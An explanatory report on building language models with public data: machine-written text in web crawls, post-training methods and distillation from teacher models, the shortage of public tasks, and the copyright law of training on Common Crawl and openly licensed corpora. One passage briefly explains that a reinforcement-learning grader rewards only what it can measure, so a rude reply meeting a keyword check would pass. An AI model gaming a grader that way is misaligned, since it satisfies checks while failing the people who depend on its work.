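The definition is broad enough to include both a page whose grammar a shop owner improved with a chatbot and one that a program generated to attract advertising. Some machine-written text is useful for training, and many developers add large amounts of it on purpose. When they do, they choose the model, the source material and the instructions, but they usually know nothing about how a machine-written web page was produced or whether its facts are right.

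Quality filters do not reliably remove even nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a program that website owners use to trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. Common Crawl saved 53 pages from one maze in 2025, and one of them entered FineWeb. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence, although it contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". A reconstruction of FineWeb's cleaning process kept 3% of the maze pages. A few such pages would do no harm among trillions of tokens, but fluent text with false facts should pass the same filters far more easily.

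The larger fear is model collapse, in which rare words and facts gradually disappear as each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024, but their strongest results came from experiments in which machine-written text replaced most or all of the human text. Common Crawl's old snapshots remain available, so developers can mix new pages with older human writing, which other researchers have found largely prevents collapse.

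Tests on actual snapshots have not shown a decline so far, but they are too old to rule one out. When Hugging Face built FineWeb, it trained small models on individual snapshots and found that snapshots from 2023 and early 2024 gave better results than most earlier ones. But in early 2024, AI had written or edited only about 7% of .com pages, compared with nearly 30% in August 2026. The rise in educational scores that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found is not entirely reassuring either, because language models tend to write in the tidy, explanatory style that such classifiers score highly.

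For most purposes, a small team can avoid machine-written text by using an older corpus. C4 and other collections from before 2022 contain almost none. By January 2025, just after the last crawl in Dolma 3, about 16% of English-only pages contained some, an estimate worked back from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates. Older text doesn't cover recent events, but a team can add recent pages from government, university and other well-connected sites, where machine-written text is least common.

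Screening a new snapshot is also affordable. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used is free and has about three billion parameters. Running it over 78 billion tokens of cleaned English would cost roughly $700 at $2 per GPU-hour, if the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training. The detector would miss some machine-written pages and reject some human-written ones. Detectors may also become less reliable as models write more like people.

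## Can a useful assistant be made without private data?

Small teams can make a useful assistant without private data, but most do it by training on the outputs of stronger models. A team using only human-written text could probably build a decent conversational model, but would struggle to train one for long office or software tasks, because few public exercises teach those skills.

### What a base model cannot do

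A base model only continues text, so testers put worked examples before each question to show what an answer looks like, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

A base model also tends not to end its replies. Kumaresan and colleagues' Tamil base model ended its replies on its own only 15% of the time, but at least 99% of the time after training on example conversations.

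Post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. An early chat version of the Tamil model got 26 everyday facts wrong. When the team turned these into four-option questions, the base model usually ranked the right answer first for 14 of them, so it had probably learned some facts that the chat version failed to produce. Practice questions do little for facts the model never learned. The chat version answered C on about 72% of multiple-choice questions, and a short trial with 3,647 practice questions changed neither this bias nor its accuracy.

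### Examples, comparisons and tasks

The three stages of post-training each need their own kind of data, which one request can illustrate. Suppose a landlord wants a message of under 40 words reminding a tenant that the rent is due on Friday:

| Stage | What the developer adds to the request | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A good answer | "Hi Sam, a quick reminder that this month's rent is due on Friday. Thanks!" |
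| Comparison | A better answer and a worse one | The message above, and a 90-word message that threatens eviction |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to check the result | A program that counts the words and looks for "Friday" |

Imitation works like pretraining, except that the model learns only from the answers. In the comparison stage, training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, so nobody has to write a good answer for it. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by the developer who led that work, describes programming data that pairs each problem with a Python solution for imitation and with test cases for reinforcement learning.

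Ettinger and colleagues have the model attempt each task several times and compare each score with the average. If three of eight attempts pass and a pass is worth one point, the average is 0.375. The program then reinforces the successful attempts with a weight of 0.625 and discourages the others with a weight of −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The useful tasks are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team dropped tasks it already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

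A grader rewards only what it can measure, so a rude message that mentions Friday would pass the landlord's test. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model only on instructions that a program could check. The model followed instructions more precisely but became worse at general conversation. Adding other kinds of tasks, including conversations graded by a language model, prevented most of this decline.

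### Why public tasks are scarce

In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) argues that small developers were lucky with pretraining and cannot expect the same luck again. He writes for Open Athena, one of the organisations behind Marin. Pretraining uses documents, which people have long preserved in libraries, archives and websites, whereas post-training uses tasks, most of which leave behind nothing that a model could attempt again when humans do them.

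Hall says that a developer who wants to turn an activity into a repeatable task must preserve the world in which it happens, the person's intent and the tools available, and then add a grader. For example, to recreate a travel agent's work rebooking a passenger after a cancelled flight, the developer would need a working copy of the airline's booking system as it stood that morning, with the same seats free. The web doesn't contain that copy, though it may contain the passenger's angry review.

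Software is the main exception, because programmers save old versions of their code, describe faults in writing and create tests. Hall uses SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repairs, to show how few usable tasks even this material yields:

| Stage of selection | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes to 12 Python projects | About 90,000 |
| Accepted changes with a described problem and a test | 11,407 |
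| Tasks that still run | 2,294 |

OpenAI later hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of the surviving tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for removal, often because the instructions were unclear or the tests unfair. A further audit found faults in about a sixth of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept. If the unreviewed tasks were no better, fewer than one in a hundred of the original changes produced a sound task.

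Faults matter less in a training set than in a test, and developers can also create tasks themselves. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues created about 50,000 tasks for SWE-smith by inserting bugs into working programs. Mathematics tasks are even easier to prepare, because each problem needs only a correct answer to check against. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data includes about 30,000 mathematics problems from public collections.

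Hall's argument is therefore strongest for work done inside private systems, such as insurance claims or customer service. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists open training environments among the questions researchers have barely explored.

### Buying tasks, or doing without

Feuer says that other new laboratories get around the shortage by buying closed datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams. The datasets for sale in Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* include repairs to complete software projects, command-line jobs with hidden checks, and professional tasks from 30 fields, each with an expert's model answer.

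Spending on this material has grown quickly. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Reuters reported that Surge AI alone had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

Epoch AI's interviews with people in the industry suggest that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a start-up could buy 500 to 5,000 tasks with its entire $1 million. Buying about 105,000 tasks, the number in the Olmo 3 Think set, would cost $21 million to $210 million, though many of the tasks in that set are short mathematics problems that would be much cheaper to write.

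Training on the tasks also takes a lot of computing. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Long tasks are part of the reason. In one day of training at Microsoft AI, a typical attempt at a mathematics or science question took seven minutes, while a typical software job took 93 minutes and 249 steps. Even if a small team got such tasks for free, it might not have enough computing to use many of them.

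The evidence that bought tasks improve a model comes partly from the sellers. AfterQuery cites a test by NVIDIA, one of its customers, in which preliminary training on AfterQuery's tasks raised a model's score on GDPval, a test of professional work, from 35.3 to 46.7. A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, complained that some suppliers collect questions that current models get wrong, package them as a benchmark and then sell data for improving on that benchmark. The complaint applies less to the NVIDIA result, because OpenAI created GDPval, but it is a reason for buyers to test whether the data improves a model on their own work.

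Marin, which depends on non-profit funding, did not buy private data for Snowball. Its team adapted open-source training tools and produced more than 100 post-trained versions of the model. The released version descends from 14 of them, through imitation, preference training, reinforcement learning and merging the parameters of several versions. Most versions got worse on at least some tests, so the team had to keep comparing them. Outside researchers helped, including one from the University of California, Berkeley, who developed a version for coding. The final model performed about as well as an OpenAI model released 14 months earlier.

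### Olmo 3's teachers

Fully open projects get most of their post-training data from stronger models, a method called distillation. AI Engineer (2026) traces OpenThoughts, one of the main public collections of reasoning data, to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Researchers outside the large companies had no comparable data, so several universities joined a start-up's project to build some.

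Olmo 3's post-training data, called Dolci, uses OpenThoughts and many other public collections. There are two versions of the data, for a Think model that reasons at length and an Instruct model that answers directly. QwQ-32B is an older reasoning model from Alibaba, and the GPT models are OpenAI's. These are the main models behind each stage:

| Data | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | QwQ-32B for mathematics, code and precise instructions; DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety | GPT-4.1 for updated answers; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 for using tools |
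| Better answers | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 32B and others, some ranked by a GPT model |
| Worse answers | Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 0.6B and other weak models |
| Grading in reinforcement learning | Rules and tests; Qwen 3 32B for chat | Rules and tests; Qwen 3 32B for chat |

The Think data contains about 2.25 million example answers and 200,000 comparisons. People wrote some of the questions, including about 76,000 from the WildChat conversations, but models wrote nearly all the answers.

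The comparisons don't require human raters or a leading model. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of Olmo 3 to imitate Qwen 3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect this was because it had already learned from better examples. When they instead trained it to prefer those same answers to ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, its score rose to 72.9, so it could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers after imitation had stopped helping.

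The larger Think model solved 66% of AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition, after imitation alone and 78% after all later training. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, its score rose from 37% to 68%, and the whole gain came from reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model reached most of its final mathematics score by imitating teachers, while automatic checks mattered more for following instructions.

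Smaller projects rely on teacher models too. Even a base model can learn from one. Puro-2B was trained on web pages that NVIDIA had rewritten with other models. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B wrote most of the replies used to train the Tamil model. Translations, nearly all by people, made up about a fifth of the Tamil model's post-training data. Kumaresan and colleagues accepted any dataset released on Hugging Face under an open licence, regardless of how its publisher had produced the text.

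The team also collected a little private data of its own. It let the public try an early version for four days in October 2026, and visitors agreed to share 534 messages. About two thirds of the replies in the first two days were failures, such as answering "hi" with a repeating list of the model's own topics. The team also learned from the messages what its users needed. Half were greetings or small talk, and 45% were in Tamil typed with Latin letters.

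Training directly on corrections of these failures did not produce a model good enough to release, so the team changed the whole training mixture and retrained from the base model. On 100 new prompts, an AI judge preferred the new model to the public version by 30 percentage points. Several things had changed at once, so it is unclear how much the visitors' messages contributed, but collecting them cost little.

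### Two meanings of "only public data"

"Only public data" can mean text people wrote and published, or anything a developer can download, including other models' outputs. Olmo 3, Puro-2B and the Tamil model qualify only if machine-written text counts as public data.

Recent crawls blur this distinction because they contain so much machine-written text, so a team that wants almost purely human writing needs older snapshots.

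Downloaded model outputs can still depend on private data. Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data secret, and Ettinger and colleagues believe that the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from the company's largest one. Olmo 3 learns from Qwen 3 32B, so it may benefit indirectly from private data that the Allen Institute has never seen. It can also pick up unwanted habits, so the institute removed examples that mentioned other developers, along with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

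The cost of developing the teacher models is harder to judge. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the official training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, at $5.576 million. An institute could afford that, so a good teacher need not come from one of the richest companies, but the figure excludes the research that preceded the run.

Whether a company can train on a model's outputs also depends on the owner's terms. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. DeepSeek R1's licence allows distillation, and QwQ-32B and Qwen 3 also have permissive licences. A company that wants to sell an assistant would therefore have less trouble with Olmo 3's Think data than with its Instruct data. The Think data doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because GPT-4.1 wrote tests for some of the code and reworded some of the chat questions.

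Defenders of this route can reply that published outputs stay available. A university can train on Dolci without paying Alibaba or asking it for access, and an open-weight model keeps working after its developer stops releasing new models. This makes the route a dependable way to reproduce abilities that open models already have.

Public datasets are less dependable for keeping up with newer models. Small teams cannot use existing datasets to teach a model skills that the source models lacked, so someone has to keep publishing outputs from newer models. Ettinger and colleagues had few reasoning models to choose from when they built their comparisons, because most developers hide their models' full reasoning. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped releasing strong models, small teams would keep what they have but lose their main source of improvement.

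### How far human-written data goes

The best evidence for using only human writing comes from LIMA, a 2023 experiment by Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta. They trained the original 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 example answers, 750 from question-and-answer forums and a how-to site and 250 they wrote themselves. People preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-4's, or saw no difference, in 43% of comparisons.

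Hall notes that Llama's pretraining text came almost entirely from the public internet. By the 6ND rule, the same pretraining would cost about $760,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so a start-up could afford to make an assistant like LIMA from human-written text. It would be good at conversation by 2023 standards, but LIMA was not trained in long reasoning or tool use.

A small set of examples also seems to work only with a strong base model. Kumaresan and colleagues followed LIMA's approach and wrote 122 questions and answers about the identity of their 2.5-billion-parameter model. The model still gave itself the wrong name and agreed with a user who said it was a version of Llama.

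Reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without example answers. DeepSeek applied it directly to V3's base model to make R1-Zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Because DeepSeek did not publish its pretraining data, outsiders could not tell how much the base model had already learned from other models' reasoning.

Ettinger and colleagues repeated the idea with open data in Olmo 3 RL-Zero. They trained the seven-billion-parameter base model on 13,300 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that, ending close to those of DAPO, an earlier project. DAPO used a Qwen model more than four times the size, trained it for about ten times as many steps and reached 50% on AIME 2024. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that learned from teachers scored 72%, so learning from teachers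 seems to add roughly 20 points, though the test settings differed.

The improvement probably did not come only from remembering leaked test questions, since scores stayed flat or fell when the team gave rewards at random. Earlier researchers had found that even random rewards could raise a Qwen model's scores, apparently by drawing out answers it had already seen.

RL-Zero still had some indirect help from teacher models. Before reinforcement learning began, the Olmo 3 base model had a short training stage that included other models' step-by-step reasoning. An early version with too little reasoning data did not learn to check its answers or go back and try another approach. This is consistent with reinforcement learning only strengthening behaviour that the model sometimes produces. RL-Zero therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a base model trained only on human writing.

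Cheap post-training can also help much smaller models. Ai2 reports that post-training raised an Olmicro model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%. The Olmicro models had already gone through a training stage on 100 billion selected tokens, so this gain did not come from a model trained only on plain web text either.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because public problems come with answers. An insurer training a model to assess claims would find no similar public collection, but it could build tasks from its own past claims and its staff's decisions on them.

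## Is it lawful to train on Common Crawl, and is openly licensed text enough?

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The European Union allows it under certain conditions. A developer can avoid most of the legal risk by training only on openly licensed text, and there is enough of it to train a model that matches a 2023 model of the same size.

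### What the licences cover

Copyright applies automatically to original writing, so most pages in Common Crawl are copyrighted even if they carry no notice. Putting a page online lets people read it but does not give them general permission to copy it. Common Crawl cannot give that permission either, and it warns in its terms of use that the pages' owners may set their own conditions.

Cleaning the pages doesn't change this. FineWeb and Dolma have an open licence, ODC-By, but *The Common Pile v0.1* points out that it covers only the collection, not the pages in it.

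Wikipedia's editors license their text under CC BY-SA, which lets anyone reuse an article if they credit its authors and release any adapted version on the same terms. These conditions are easy to meet when republishing an article, but it is unclear whether they apply to a model trained on millions of articles. Tracing a model's answer back to particular articles is also still a research problem.

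In a brief to the judge in the newspapers' case against OpenAI, the Wikimedia Foundation argued that training is fair use, but that a chatbot must follow the licence and give credit when it fetches a page to answer a question (reported by Rijo, 2026, in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). The foundation's view does not bind Wikipedia's editors, who keep the copyright in what they write.

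### The United States

Fair use is a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the person copied and the effect on the market for the original. These are the main cases for a developer of language models:

| Case | What the developer copied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, to train Claude | June 2025: training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
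| Kadrey v. Meta | Books, to train Llama | June 2025: fair use, because the authors showed too little harm |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Summaries of points of law, to train a search tool | September 2026: an appeals court rejected fair use |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | News articles, to train GPT models | Awaiting a ruling in November 2026 |

The two rulings of June 2025 came from trial judges in California and do not bind other courts. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup considered training separately from how the company had obtained its books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that authors with better evidence might often win, because machine-written books could flood the market and crowd out human ones, a theory lawyers call market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*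 (2026) stresses that both results depended on the evidence before the judge. The US Copyright Office similarly concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. This overstates the settlement's reach, because Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use and the remaining claims were about pirated copies. Common Crawl mostly saves pages that websites send to any visitor, although it has also picked up some pages from pirate sites.

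The Ross decision, on 29 September 2026, was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search tool for lawyers and trained it on material derived from the summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for Westlaw, a legal database. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence, that Ross then got the content through another company, and that Ross sold the tool as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026).

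Lawyers disagree about what the decision means for language models. Madigan (2026), taking the rightsholders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that it weakens AI developers' fair use defence. Mills goes further, reading it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. If Mills is right, training on news articles would be especially risky, because OpenAI and Amazon already pay for them.

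But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Ross's tool did not generate text. The tool also competed directly with the product Ross had copied from, whereas a general chatbot is a much less obvious replacement for a gardening blog in its training data. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong even about the summaries, because copyright should not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

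The New York Times case matters most for users of Common Crawl, because it is about web pages and the newspaper's complaint cites Common Crawl's large share of GPT-3's training text. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the publishers were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works. OpenAI has quoted 20 outside briefs in its favour, including one from the US government.

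One of the publishers' allegations is that OpenAI's text-extraction programs stripped out copyright notices, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). US law can penalise the removal of such notices separately from the copying. Programs such as Trafilatura routinely drop page footers, where the notices usually are, so a broad ruling for the publishers on this point could affect most web corpora.

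### The European Union

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. For scientific research, universities, research institutes, libraries and museums may copy anything they can lawfully access, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Everyone else, including companies, may also copy unless the owner has opted out, which for online text must be done in a machine-readable form. A start-up therefore has to check for opt-outs that a university doing research can ignore.

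German courts have begun to define the limits of these exceptions. A photographer sued LAION, the non-profit that built an image dataset from Common Crawl's links, for downloading one of his pictures. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court treated the lyrics stored in the parameters as copies that the exception does not cover. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling. If other courts agree with the Munich court, removing duplicates will have a legal benefit too, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

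Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle this question for every member state. In 2025, a Hungarian court referred a case about Google's chatbot to it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some technical paperwork but not from these two duties.

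Many small models fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a language model as general-purpose only if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $140,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Puro-2B used about a sixth of that threshold, and the smaller Olmo 3 model used two and a half times the threshold. The stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" normally start at 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $14 million, which is more than a small organisation can spend on a training run.

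Respecting opt-outs is harder with an old crawl, because a site may have blocked crawlers after Common Crawl saved its pages. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, applied websites' newer robots.txt rules to older snapshots. A small team could do the same with a list of blocked domains. An experiment by Dongyang Fan and colleagues suggests that its model would probably lose little general knowledge.

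### How the risk falls on a small organisation

In the United States, the owner of registered works can claim $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum rate, 1,334 works would use up a start-up's $1 million budget. The minimum for the 10.8 million works in the New York Times case would be $8.1 billion if each counted separately, although a court might count many articles as one work.

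A publisher has little to gain from winning such a sum against an organisation that cannot pay it, so large companies are more attractive targets. But a small competitor can still be at risk. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020, and Ross shut down in January 2021, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Ross was long defunct when it first lost on fair use, as Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) noted, so even a win would have come years too late to save it.

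For a hobbyist or a university group, a takedown demand is probably more likely than a lawsuit. Langlais and colleagues cite GEITje, a Dutch model whose developer withdrew it after complaints about its training text. Hugging Face removed a widely used set of mathematics problems after a copyright notice. Langlais and colleagues point out that such removals waste the work of independent developers and small research groups, and prevent others from repeating experiments.

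Openness makes an organisation easier to challenge legally. Publishing a corpus is a separate act of copying, so a ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily cover it. Authors can also search an open corpus for their work, which they can't do if the corpus is secret. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked on the Common Pile, writes in its announcement of *The Common Pile v0.1* that researchers at some companies have cited lawsuits as the reason they cannot publish work on data. A fully open developer such as the Allen Institute therefore takes a risk that a company can partly avoid by keeping its data secret.

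### The publishers' dispute with Common Crawl

Publishers have also challenged Common Crawl directly. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive had opened a "back door" for AI companies to train on paywalled news. He also wrote that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers about this, in a passage that beSpacific reproduced in *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*.

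Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denies that its crawler goes "behind paywalls". His denial is partly compatible with the claim that the crawler collects paywalled articles. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor, then use code in the browser to hide it from people who have not paid. The crawler saves the page without running that code, so it can get the whole text without a password.

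The accusation of lying concerns what Common Crawl told publishers about deleting their articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* (2025) recounts that it said removal was under way and reported progress of 50%, 70% and 80%. But The Atlantic found articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers still in the archive. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, rejected the accusation the same day, saying that the foundation starts removing material promptly when asked and had never called the work instantaneous or complete. Pages are hard to delete because each archive file contains thousands of them and an index records their exact positions. This explains the delay, but it doesn't show whether the progress reports were accurate.

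Common Crawl's links with AI companies have added to the distrust. It has received donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it hosts several training datasets made from its crawls, including one for NVIDIA, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

Two American trade groups have since sent legal letters. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl* (2026) dates the first, from the News/Media Alliance, to 29 April 2026. Besides deletion, the Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* calls on Common Crawl to prohibit AI uses of its archive and to say publicly that it cannot authorise anyone to use the pages. A ban would hurt small developers most, because the largest companies have their own crawlers.

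The second letter came from Digital Content Next, which represents many large publishers. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that the group had told Common Crawl to stop collecting and sharing its members' protected content and to remove what it already had. The group argued that copyright "is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask to be excluded. It also said that Common Crawl's statements about deletion might amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment.

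Common Crawl's main concession is a public registry of the legal opt-out requests it has received, which it launched in September 2025. The registry includes the BBC, The Guardian, Reuters and, in a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, more than 900 news sites. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data did not know about these requests. Skrenta (2026) says in *Common Crawl Foundation*, a second-quarter update, that work on the registry continues.

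Developers can use the registry to remove these sites from any Common Crawl corpus. Those who ignore it will find it harder to claim ignorance, which could matter if a court has to decide whether they copied wilfully.

The letters are demands, not lawsuits, but publishers have begun to pursue other suppliers of web data. In November 2026 The New York Times and several regional newspapers accused Brave, which makes a web browser and search engine, of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Common Crawl charges nothing, which may help its defence, but Digital Content Next also accuses it of knowingly supplying companies that infringe copyright.

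### The Common Pile

The Common Pile is the most careful attempt to avoid these problems with English text. EleutherAI and a group of universities and companies spent two years collecting eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted only works that are in the public domain or under a licence, such as Wikipedia's, that lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This rule excludes works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

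Very little of Common Crawl is openly licensed. The team searched 52 snapshots for pages with a suitable Creative Commons mark. A mark may cover only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those that were openly licensed throughout. After cleaning, 6.9 million pages remained, or about 15 billion tokens. Without the licence restriction, 52 snapshots would yield about four trillion tokens at Dolma 3's average of 78 billion per snapshot, so the restriction removed more than 99% of the usable text.

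The headline size is also misleading, because nearly five of the eight terabytes are raw program code. Cleaning reduced the whole collection to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens, and more than a third of that is patents. These are the main sources in the mix used for training:

| Source | Cleaned size (gigabytes) | Times read | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
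| Program code | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| Research papers from many fields | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Medical papers | 147 | 1 | 3.7% |
| StackExchange questions and answers | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| Common Crawl pages | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |

The team chose these proportions by training a small model on each large source and comparing the results. The largest sources were often not the best, so the mix uses only a quarter of the patents. Wikipedia and its sister sites make up a far larger share of this mix than of the data in Olmo 3's main stage.

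### What Comma can do

The team trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and one on two trillion. By the 6ND rule, the runs would cost about $58,000 and $117,000. The longer run used the same mix twice, so the model read some sources up to 16 times. The table compares it with Llama 2 7B, Meta's 2023 model, which also had two trillion tokens, and with Qwen 3 8B, which had 36 trillion:

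| Test | Task | Comma | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | Short programs, ten attempts each | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | Practical household tasks | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | – | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |

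Comma's average is higher because of the two coding tests. Without them, Llama 2 would lead by 62.1 to 60.6. Comma is therefore roughly level overall with Llama 2, a 2023 model trained on the same amount of text.

Its weakness on HellaSwag probably comes from the kind of text it was trained on. Qwen 3, with 18 times as much training text, scores barely higher than Llama 2 on that test. People tend to describe cooking, sport and home repairs on personal blogs and hobby sites, and few of those have open licences.

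A smaller experiment measured the cost of the restriction more directly. The team trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections and averaged the scores on seven tests:

| Collection | Text allowed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Any web page | 43.7 |
| Common Pile, training mix | Open licences and public domain | 40.8 |
| Common Corpus | Open licences and public domain, many languages | 37.6 |
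| KL3M | As above, but without licences like Wikipedia's | 36.2 |

FineWeb leads the Common Pile by about three points. The two are level on science questions and academic knowledge, and most of the gap comes from HellaSwag and PIQA. EleutherAI says FineWeb does better because it starts with far more text and can keep only the best. KL3M's developers apply a stricter rule than the Common Pile and reject licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms, which leaves them with almost nothing but government documents.

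The amount of openly licensed text becomes a limit only on larger budgets. Under the 20-to-1 rule, 460 billion tokens are enough for a 23-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $88,000 to train. By the same rule, training on all of the text four times would support a run of about $1.4 million, if repeated text were as good as new text and the patents were as useful as the rest. A start-up could therefore spend its whole budget on openly licensed English, but an institute with $10 million would run short. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile's text dates from after 2020.

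### Other languages

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens and covers many more languages. Much of it comes from sources that web crawls miss, such as scanned newspapers, old books and financial reports. When Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of the pages overlapped. So it could be a useful addition to a web corpus, even for a developer who isn't worried about copyright.

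Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10 billion is enough only for a model with 500 million parameters, so most teams would have to repeat the text or mix languages. Later collections cover a single language. German Commons, released in October 2025, has 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German.

There is limited evidence that Common Corpus produces good models. Pleias trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on it using 23,040 H100-hours, which would cost about $46,000. The model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B at recognising correct grammar across languages, scoring 79.7% against 79.9%. But it chose the right ending for a short story only 52.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for Gemma and 50% for guessing. Langlais and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of other small models, which is fair for grammar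 but overstates how well the model understands stories.

### Where the line blurs

Text labelled as openly licensed may not be free to use, because someone may have reposted a copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to give. This practice is known as licence laundering. The Common Pile's developers left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because they did not trust the licence information. Common Corpus uses both. For YouTube, the Common Pile's developers instead chose more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them. They acknowledge that their dataset probably still contains some mislabelled text.

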